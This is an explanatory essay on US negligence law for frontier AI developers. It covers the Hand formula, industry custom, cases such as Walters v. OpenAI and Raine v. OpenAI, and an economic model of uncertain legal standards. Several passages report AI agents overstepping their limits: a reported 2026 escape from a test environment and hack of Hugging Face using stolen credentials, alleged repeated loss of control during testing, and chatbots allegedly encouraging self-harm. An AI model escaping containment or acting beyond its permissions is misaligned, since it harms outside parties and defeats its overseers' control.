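# Legal standards of reasonable care for AI developers and their effect on release and testing decisions

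## What does "reasonable care" mean for a company that builds AI models?

Negligence is the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States it is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. Each state has its own version, but all of them require people and companies to take the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. A jury usually decides whether they did after the harm has happened.

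That duty already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care requires of such a company, so a developer cannot predict what level of care a court will require. This uncertainty affects how much the developer tests a model, when it releases the model and how much of the test results it publishes.

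Developers have to test a model to learn what it will do. A model is an enormous array of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training on vast quantities of text. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, as they would in ordinary software, and they mostly cannot tell from the weights how it will behave. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which evaluations it runs and which results require safeguards, delay or a halt.

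### The four elements, in one invented case

Suppose the caretaker of an apartment building asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. He follows the answer and mixes two cleaning products, which give off a toxic gas. The gas reaches the apartment above and damages the lungs of a tenant who has never used the chatbot. She sues the developer, and to win she must establish duty, breach, causation and damage.

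The tenant has no contract with the developer, but the duty of care does not require one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. A judge decides whether the duty exists for a whole category of conduct, such as releasing chatbots that give household advice, rather than for one accident. Under the case law collected in *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), one of California's standard jury instructions, a judge should make an exception to the general duty only where public policy clearly supports it. The considerations include how foreseeable the harm was, how heavy a burden the duty would place on defendants, and whether they can buy insurance. If the bad advice had only cost the tenant money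 or frightened her, her claim would probably have failed at this stage, because the duty covers purely financial or purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care. Suppose the developer spent weeks evaluating whether the model would help with chemical weapons and no time on household chemicals. The tenant's lawyers would argue that any careful company would have checked such an ordinary question. The developer would reply that people ask a chatbot millions of ordinary questions and that nobody can check them all. The jury must choose between these arguments with little guidance. In California, the judge reads out the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), which has four general sentences. The last says that jurors "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.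 The instruction doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how much they may cost.

The standard is objective, so a developer is not excused because it honestly did its best. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would face the same expectations, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique would excuse neither. They would not be expected to adopt new research that has not yet become established practice. The care required also rises with the danger, so a model that could help someone attack a power grid calls for more testing than one that recommends films.

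The tenant must prove both factual and legal causation. For factual causation, she must show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. She can easily prove that the chatbot gave the answer, since the caretaker has the conversation on his phone. It is harder to prove that the missing evaluation would have caught the answer and that the developer would then have fixed it. Legal causation, or proximate cause, excludes injuries that are too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant responsible for. The developer might blame the caretaker because he did the pouring, but it can expect people who ask for instructions to follow them. It might also blame the model's unpredictability. Choi finds that argument weak because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible, provided it should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

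The case would be harder if the caretaker had meant to poison the tenant. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for a third party's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it look foreseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, and states may well divide over AI in the same way.

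Damage, the remaining element, is the injury to the tenant's lungs. Without an injury there is no claim, however reckless the conduct. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Likewise, a developer that skips its evaluations is not liable for negligence if no injury results.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care precisely comes from a court case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but the man employed to look after it had left the evening before, and nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

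Judge Learned Hand took up the question in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a federal appeal. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

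A developer could do the same sum for an extra month of testing. Say the month costs $20 million in salaries, computing and delayed sales. Without it there is a 3 per cent chance that the model causes a $2 billion accident; with it the chance is 1 per cent. What counts is the part of the risk that the precaution removes, here two percentage points:

P × L = 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million.

If an extra month of testing costs $20 million and would reduce expected harm by more than that, reasonable care requires it. Suppose that another month, also costing $20 million, would lower the chance of a $2 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That month would reduce expected harm by only $10 million, so the developer may release the model without it.

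The result depends heavily on what B includes. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts the benefits that people forgo when the defendant holds back. If the first month's delay also deprived users of $30 million worth of useful work, B would be $50 million and the formula would no longer require the delay.

Juries are rarely told to calculate like this. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, reviewed the standard instructions of 48 states and found a cost-benefit test only in Louisiana's, where it is optional. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, points out that many courts do give juries a cost-benefit instruction in disputes over product design, so leaving it out elsewhere seems deliberate. The *Anna C* case itself had no jury, because judges alone try shipping cases.

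Scholars disagree about how much the Hand formula matters to judges. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, describes a large gap between jury instructions, which leave the reasonable person undefined, and appeal courts, which typically interpret negligence in cost-benefit terms. Wright doubts that appeal courts do this. By his count, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge and decided none of them by it, and state courts cited the barge case just 49 times between 1947 and mid-2002. Judges could still be weighing costs and risks without citing any authority, as the formula's main champion, the judge and scholar Richard Posner, believed they did. Grady's account is the most useful for a developer. He finds that judges use cost-benefit reasoning chiefly to throw out weak claims, where the omitted precaution would have cost more than it saved,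 and otherwise leave juries almost free to decide either way. A good calculation can therefore end a lawsuit early, but it does not bind a jury. Each jury also disbands after its verdict, as Kelley and Wendt note, so the next one may judge nearly identical conduct differently.

### Industry custom

Because they have so little other guidance, lawyers on both sides look to what other companies do. The leading case is another of Judge Hand's decisions about boats. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds, but the radio receivers on the two tugs were not working. Four other tows had heard an earlier, milder forecast and taken shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that the trade had not generally adopted radios, since only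 one company supplied them to its tugs.

Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable for not having working radios. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what is required. That remark went further than the case required. Hand saw no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and some did not, and he could simply find that those with radios were right and the others "too slack". This narrower ground may matter more for AI. If one developer runs a cheap, reliable evaluation and its rivals skip it, a person injured by a rival's model can point to the careful company as the standard the rival should have met.

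Courts have applied the rule to testing before. In a 1974 Washington case, the court held ophthalmologists negligent even though their profession did not routinely give patients under forty a pressure test for glaucoma. Go Syfert's legal reference page *The Tj Hooper* lists the case among later decisions.

Custom still counts as evidence. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, published on NMOneSource, complying with industry customs or government standards helps to show ordinary care but does not prove it. Departing from them tends to carry more weight than complying. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failing to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, and violating a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence.

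Courts usually apply a gentler rule to physicians and attorneys, who avoid liability if they follow an accepted practice of their profession, even a minority one. Choi argues that this "customary care" standard might suit AI developers better than reasonable care while their methods are changing so fast. It would protect a developer that tested as some respectable part of the field tests, but it would also keep courts from requiring more care than the field already takes, a limit Hand rejected for tugs.

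### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the tenant would not need to argue about testing. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities and seldom apply strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. A strictly liable developer would still have a reason to test, because evaluations can prevent accidents, but it could not use them as a defence.

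Whether strict liability would be an improvement on negligence is disputed. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, largely because a jury can weigh a model's benefits to people other than its developer. A developer that had to pay for every harm, and could not charge for all those benefits, might hold back abilities that do more good than harm. Choi grants that strict liability pushes whoever knows most about preventing harm to use that knowledge. But if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them.

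Product liability focuses on what a company sold rather than on how it behaved. The tenant would argue that the chatbot was defective, for example because it was less safe than consumers can legitimately expect. This liability is a mixture that varies from state to state, and much of it now depends on what was reasonable, although people often call it strict. It is also unclear whether a model is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software, and he thinks the case for treating models as products is harder to make than the first court to rule on the matter assumed. Even if models are products, product liability applies to commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from a stolen model, a model that a developer uses only internally, or many of the models that developers give away. Negligence can cover all of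 these.

### Punitive damages and discovery

If the tenant wins, compensation covers losses such as her medical bills and lost wages. The jury may also award punitive damages, which punish conduct such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger, so what the developer knew matters. A company that never thought to ask the model about drains was careless at worst, but the jury might want to punish the company if its own evaluation had produced the dangerous answer and a manager released the model anyway.

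Punitive damages are hard to reconcile with the Hand formula. Wright argues that most people think it wrong to expose others to substantial risks for one's own profit, even when the expected profit exceeds the expected harm, and that juries often punish companies for doing so. A memo showing that another month of testing would have cost more than it saved could therefore anger a jury even if it persuaded a judge that the company had taken reasonable care.

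Such memos come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The tenant cannot tell from outside which evaluations the developer ran, what they showed or who read the results, but her lawyers can demand the test records and the e-mails about them. Ramakrishnan expects that people injured by egregious model behaviour will usually find enough evidence this way to get to a jury. But discovery is expensive, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can hope for and may deter some from suing. The great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so a developer's files will more often affect the size of a settlement than a verdict.

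### Where a developer can be careless

A developer can face a legal claim over its conduct at any stage of a model's life, starting with testing. It may test too little or test dangerously. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Ramakrishnan cites a later, similar incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's database.

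Storage matters because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A developer that guards them poorly may be liable for what a thief does with them if a court finds the thief's conduct foreseeable. A jury can also examine the decision to release a model and how the company released it, including whether it evaluated the potential for misuse, which safeguards it added, and whether it kept the model on its own servers or published the weights for anyone to download.

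Fault can be easiest to prove in how a company monitors its model after release. If other users had reported the drain-cleaning answer a month before the tenant's injury, her lawyers could ask why the company had not corrected it, and would hardly need to argue about evaluations before release. A developer that hosts its own model can correct or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, so nearly all of its precautions have to come before release.

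## Why can a developer not know in advance how much testing is enough?

A developer must decide how much to test before any court has examined its work. The law doesn't list the dangers to look for or specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. A carmaker faces the same open-ended standard but can consult decades of decided cases. AI developers have very few cases to consult, and the models they test change from year to year.

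### No agreed method

Reasonable care is easiest to define where people broadly agree on how to do a job well. Choi doubts that AI developers have reached such agreement, partly because of the history of ordinary software. People have long tried to define reasonable software development, but they have split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is obviously safer. If two qualified experts recommend incompatible methods to a jury, the jurors have no settled practice to check either one against.

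Government guidance has not settled how much testing is enough. Choi's example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST lists qualities an AI system should have, such as safety, resilience and fairness, but leaves the choice of measurements and pass marks to human judgment. It also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure these qualities. Two developers could therefore follow the framework using different evaluations and thresholds, and each could tell a jury that it had complied.

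Choi sees some hope that AI developers could settle on common tests more easily than the whole software industry could, because commercial developers use fairly similar techniques and few companies have the skills and money to build the most capable models. But developers who build their models in the same way may still disagree about when they have tested them enough.

The dangers also change, sometimes in less time than many lawsuits take. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, as Ramakrishnan records, it reported that one of its models had reached that point. Because the care required rises with the danger, biological testing that was ample for the earlier models could fall short of reasonable care for the later one.

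Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. But the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that disagreement about AI's risks makes liability more useful, because regulators need some consensus before they can write a rule, whereas a court can wait for an actual injury. That may be a good reason for society to use liability, but a developer still can't know how much testing is enough when it has to decide.

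### Judgment after the harm

Jurors judge a developer's testing already knowing which failure occurred, whereas the developer had to choose which of many thousands of possible failures to look for. A test that would have caught that failure will seem more obvious in court than it did beforehand, even though the jury is supposed to consider only what the developer could have foreseen.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that hindsight puts a jury in a better position than a regulator to estimate how dangerous a model was, because the jury knows how the model failed, while the regulator had to guess in advance. The developer also had to guess in advance, so the jury will judge its decisions using information the developer never had.

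Other developers will also learn less from verdicts than they might expect, and even less from settlements. A jury usually returns a general verdict, which gives the winner and the sum but no reasons. Ramakrishnan points out that jurors typically settle breach and causation together in this way. Suppose a jury orders a developer to pay $50 million after hearing that it tested for too short a time, chose the wrong tests and ignored a warning from its staff. Its rivals cannot tell which of these persuaded the jury, so they do not know whether to test for longer, test differently or listen to their staff.

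### Differences between states

Negligence is state law, and Choi notes that states vary in how they word, interpret and apply its elements. Weil thinks people exaggerate this problem, since the basic principles are remarkably consistent across the country. He is right about the principles, but a developer needs to predict results, and courts that share the same principles can still reach different results on the same facts.

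One such point is whether software counts as a product. In 2023, two courts in California considered claims that social media had harmed young people. A federal judge held that some of the platforms' design features could be products. A state judge held that the platforms were not products under California law, but allowed the negligence claims to continue. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. Ramakrishnan cites all three decisions as signs of how unsettled the question is.

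State legislatures are adding further differences. One California statute bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed chatbot laws with different penalties. A developer that releases its model nationwide cannot tailor its tests to just one state's laws.

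### Would another test have prevented the harm?

A developer that tested too little may still win if the injured person cannot connect her injury to the missing tests. Scholars call this required connection tortious-aspect causation, and the tenant with damaged lungs would find it the hardest part of causation to prove.

In an ordinary civil case she must prove this to be more likely than not. Suppose the experts agree that another month of testing had a 60 per cent chance of producing the harmful answer, and that a developer who had seen that answer would have acted on it with a probability of 70 per cent. The chance that the extra month would have prevented the injury is

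0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

That is below one half, so under the ordinary rule she recovers nothing, although the extra month might well have been worth its cost. If both estimates rise to 80 per cent, the product is 0.64 and she can recover her whole loss. A modest shift in expert opinion therefore makes the difference between full liability and none, and the developer cannot know years ahead what the experts will say.

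Weil argues that this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace a harmful answer through the inner workings of a model. In an abstract published by LexBlog, the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld reports that AI's opacity has led many scholars to think negligence will usually be infeasible to prove.

Ramakrishnan thinks a model's opacity matters little for breach. In cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates. They don't need to understand every calculation inside a model to decide whether its developer was careless, just as they don't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was. He takes the causation problem more seriously, but answers that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when the ordinary ones would defeat a whole class of deserving claims.

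In a good number of cases, courts have held defendants liable without direct proof that their negligence caused the harm. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning, since she can hardly prove what she would have done. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Quite possibly no search would have found him alive, but a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed double the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a court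 may infer that the negligence caused it.

These cases help some plaintiffs more than others. A search is meant to find a missing sailor, and a dose limit is meant to prevent overdoses, but an evaluation prevents harm only if it elicits the dangerous behaviour and somebody acts on the result. The precedents fit well if a developer skipped a standard test of whether its chatbot encourages self-harm and the chatbot then encouraged a user to harm himself. They fit less well if the plaintiff complains only that testing was too short in general.

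Ramakrishnan also finds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A developer therefore cannot rely on causation as a separate defence, because if its testing looks bad enough, a court may not insist on firm proof that better testing would have helped.

### Can the decision to release be careless?

Suppose a developer uses every test and safeguard that its rivals use, but still believes there is a 2 per cent chance that the model will do serious harm in a way nobody yet knows how to prevent. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court could call the release itself careless.

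Weil compares AI developers to a driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a lighter car would have done as well as an SUV. He expects courts to treat AI in the same way. They would ask whether the company used well-established safety practices, including established techniques for alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this to behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". He argues that a negligence claim has no basis if no reasonable precaution was available. This is one of his main reasons for preferring strict liability.

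Economists would describe Weil's point as a distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan replies that this distinction does not settle the matter, because releasing a risky model could count as either releasing too much or taking too little care. He finds the second description more natural. He also thinks courts can find an activity negligent if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk.

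His best American authority is *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision about a diet drug. The court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". A better warning would not cure that breach. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

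Both cases support the principle, but neither comes close to condemning the release of a useful model. The woman in *Bolton* lost because cricket balls were so rarely hit out of the ground that the risk to her was tiny. The Pennsylvania test is severe, and a model that helps millions of people with ordinary work would seldom meet it. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of tort law, a judge may weigh wider social concerns and rule that a manufacturer has no duty to refrain from making a product.

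In the 2025 essay, Weil supports his prediction with the driving analogy and cites no decided cases. Ramakrishnan gives a good answer to the analogy. He says society has long accepted the ordinary risks of driving, including pointless trips, but has not accepted the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously in ways their makers cannot predict. He doubts that a company would impress jurors by saying it could not have prevented the harm. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a company that released a model while believing it could not control the danger might also face punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers facing such claims all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

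If Weil is right, a developer that matches established practice has done enough and may release the model with whatever risk remains. On Ramakrishnan's view, no amount of testing is enough by itself, because a thorough evaluation may reveal a danger so large that a careful company would not release the model. The two views conflict most when the only precaution left is to keep the model off the market, and less over partial measures, such as a short delay or a first release to a small group of users, because a court can treat those as precautions.

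### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia trial court came close to Weil's position in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the chatbot invented an account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the court granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence.

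The court gave several reasons, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, would not have taken the statement as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown even negligence. To do so, he needed evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used and that OpenAI had fallen short of them, but he produced neither. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors of this kind, and Walters did not rebut that testimony.

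Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent company would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge rejected the argument because it would have made OpenAI liable however careful its procedures were, which would in effect be strict liability. On this point the ruling supports Weil's prediction that courts will look for a missing precaution rather than find the release itself negligent.

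The case is weaker support than it first appears. Defamation law compares a publisher with others in its profession, while a claim for physical injury uses the general standard of reasonable care, under which a whole industry can be found careless. False statements about a radio host are also much less serious than the dangers that worry Ramakrishnan, and one trial court's decision does not bind others.

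The burden of proof is the more useful part of *Walters* for developers. A plaintiff who cannot say what a careful developer would have done will lose, and that is hard to say as long as the field has no agreed method. But the court did not decide how much testing is enough. The plaintiff did not contradict the evidence that OpenAI did more than its competitors, which a better-prepared plaintiff would have disputed with her own expert. A competitor that did less than OpenAI could not have made the same argument.

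### Garcia and Raine

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended before anyone had to prove anything about testing. The mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbots playing invented characters. The company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 the judge largely denied the request and held that the chatbot was a product for product liability purposes.

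Ramakrishnan treats the refusal as early evidence for his view that plaintiffs like her will usually reach a jury. The evidence is weak, because the mother had not yet needed to prove what the company did or failed to do. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, before any court had decided whether the company took reasonable care.

*Raine v. OpenAI* deals more directly with the amount of testing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o, the model behind it. According to their complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. The complaint alleges that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one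 week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI states that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with state-of-the-art checks concerning users' mental health, and that the model passed. It says it continued testing after release and updated its models in response. It also alleges that Raine already had a mental illness. The rushed week described in the complaint and the thorough testing described in the answer are claims the parties hope to prove, not findings.

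The two accounts are partly compatible, since a week of intensive work could include good tests. If the case reached a jury, the family could use OpenAI's original plan as the standard, because the law does not set one, and argue that the company itself had thought months were necessary. OpenAI could answer that plans change and that results matter more than the time spent. To settle causation, the jury would then have to decide whether the lost weeks would have exposed how the chatbot behaved with a vulnerable teenager, and whether OpenAI would have changed or delayed the model as a result.

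Six other complaints that Ramakrishnan lists from November and December 2025 also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing. One concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after the chatbot had confirmed his delusions about her. That complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had shortened the tests. The repetition shows that plaintiffs' lawyers think the allegation about testing will persuade a jury, but it does not make the allegation more likely to be true, since later complaints can borrow from earlier ones.

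Ramakrishnan's account of the litigation up to July 2026 includes no case in which a jury found the developer of a general-purpose AI model negligent. Developers therefore still have to infer the standard of care from pleadings, early rulings and settlements.

### California's suit over OpenAI's internal testing

The most detailed accusations about testing concern models that OpenAI had not released. On 21 July 2026, the company announced that an AI agent (a model that uses software on its own to carry out tasks) had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

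California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes well beyond what OpenAI announced in July. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. He says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

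No court has ruled on these allegations. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Boone that the company takes the problem seriously, has published detailed technical reports and has strengthened its safeguards. He said the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

California claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, and that the company broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. Bonta wants the court to order changes in the company's practices, impose civil penalties and take away any profits from the conduct. These claims suit a state that wants to prevent another incident. California does not plead negligence, which would require it to identify an injury that the duty of care covers. Much of the harm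 from a hacked database is financial, and the duty covers financial harm only in narrow circumstances.

The suit still matters for negligence because California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Its reason is that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. An injured person suing for negligence would have to prove much the same thing, since reasonable care depends on the risks a careful company would have anticipated. If internal warnings about weak test environments come out in the suit, later plaintiffs may be able to use them. A ruling for California would not automatically establish negligence, but it could give other courts a detailed example of what a developer should have expected.

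Other developers have also had notice since July. Before then, a company might have argued that an escape from a test environment followed by an attack on a stranger was too far-fetched to plan for, but that argument is now very hard to make. OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit has a similar difficulty. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can argue that it is no worse than its rivals, but none of these labs can easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

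The case also suggests that more testing is not always safer. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. A developer may have good reason to do this, because it cannot measure a model's full hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. But a company that doubles such hacking tests may reduce the risk from release while increasing the risk that a model escapes during testing, so a jury could fault it for testing too little or for testing without enough containment.

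Other government suits focus less on testing. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states allege that it harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

On 12 November a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, and they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

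## Does an unclear standard produce too much care or too little?

A developer that cannot tell how much testing a court will require might test for longer than the danger warrants to avoid liability, which economists call over-compliance. It might also test too little, because a court may excuse it anyway. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell showed that an unclear standard can have either effect and derived the condition that determines which. They also published the argument in a law review, as *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), and in an economics journal, as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

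### How the model works

In the model, a company chooses how much care to take. More care costs money and lowers the expected harm to others, but each further step prevents less harm than the one before. Society does best if the company stops where the next step would cost more than the harm it prevents, as in the Hand formula.

If courts set the standard at exactly this point and everybody knows it, the company will take that much care. More care would be wasted because the company already owes nothing for accidents, while slightly less would make it liable for every accident that follows, including those a careful company would also have had.

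If a company knows only the range of standards a court might apply, extra care benefits it in two ways. Extra care prevents some harm, but the company counts only part of that benefit because it might never have had to pay for the harm, which pushes it towards too little care. Extra care also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent, which could spare it from paying damages for all the harm that remains. This second benefit pushes the company towards too much care, because society gains nothing when the cost of the harm merely moves from the company to the victims.

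Starting from the level of care that is best for society, the company will therefore take extra care if

(fall in the chance of liability) × (remaining harm) > (chance of escaping liability) × (cost of the extra care).

When a little extra care costs as much as the harm it prevents, the right-hand side is the part of the benefit that the company ignores. Calfee and Craswell showed that courts' mistakes can distort care even when courts are as likely to ask for too much as too little. Richard Posner and others had suggested that mistakes would distort care only if courts tended to err in one direction.

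### A worked example

Imagine a developer whose testing costs $10 million a week. After x weeks of testing, the expected harm from its model is $200 million × e^(−x/5), so every five weeks of testing remove about 63 per cent of the harm that was left. The total cost to society, in millions of dollars, is

10x + 200e^(−x/5).

Another week of testing prevents harm at a rate of 40e^(−x/5). Testing should stop when that equals the weekly cost of 10, which happens when e^(−x/5) = 1/4, so

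x = 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.9 weeks.

By then the developer has spent $69 million and the remaining expected harm is $50 million.

The developer does not know what a court will require. It believes that the required number of weeks follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on 6.9. The standard deviation measures how widely the possible standards spread: about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre. If a court finds the developer careless, it pays for all the harm. It therefore tries to minimise

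10x + 200e^(−x/5) × (probability that the required number of weeks exceeds x).

At 6.9 weeks the developer has an even chance of being liable. Another week of testing would prevent about $10 million of harm, and the developer would expect to pay for half of that, so preventing it saves the developer $5 million. The extra week would also lower the chance of liability, at a rate of about 40 percentage points a week if the standard deviation is one week. With $50 million of harm remaining, that reduction is worth $20 million. The total benefit to the developer is $25 million and the week costs $10 million, so it keeps testing.

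With a standard deviation of six weeks, another week of testing lowers the chance of liability by less than 7 percentage points, which is worth $3.3 million. The week's total benefit is $8.3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops testing before 6.9 weeks. With a standard deviation of 15 weeks, the benefit is $6.3 million, and the developer stops even earlier.

To find exactly where it stops, write P for the probability that the court requires more than x weeks and f for the height of the bell curve at x. The developer stops when

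40e^(−x/5) × P + 200e^(−x/5) × f = 10.

This has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it easily. With a standard deviation of one week, the two terms are about $1 million and $9 million at eight weeks, so the developer stops at eight weeks.

| Standard deviation of the court's standard | Weeks of testing | Chance that a court finds the developer careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the standard is known) | 6.9 | 0% |
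| 1 week | 8.0 | 14% |
| 4 weeks | 6.9 | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 6.3 | 54% |
| 15 weeks | 5.0 | 55% |

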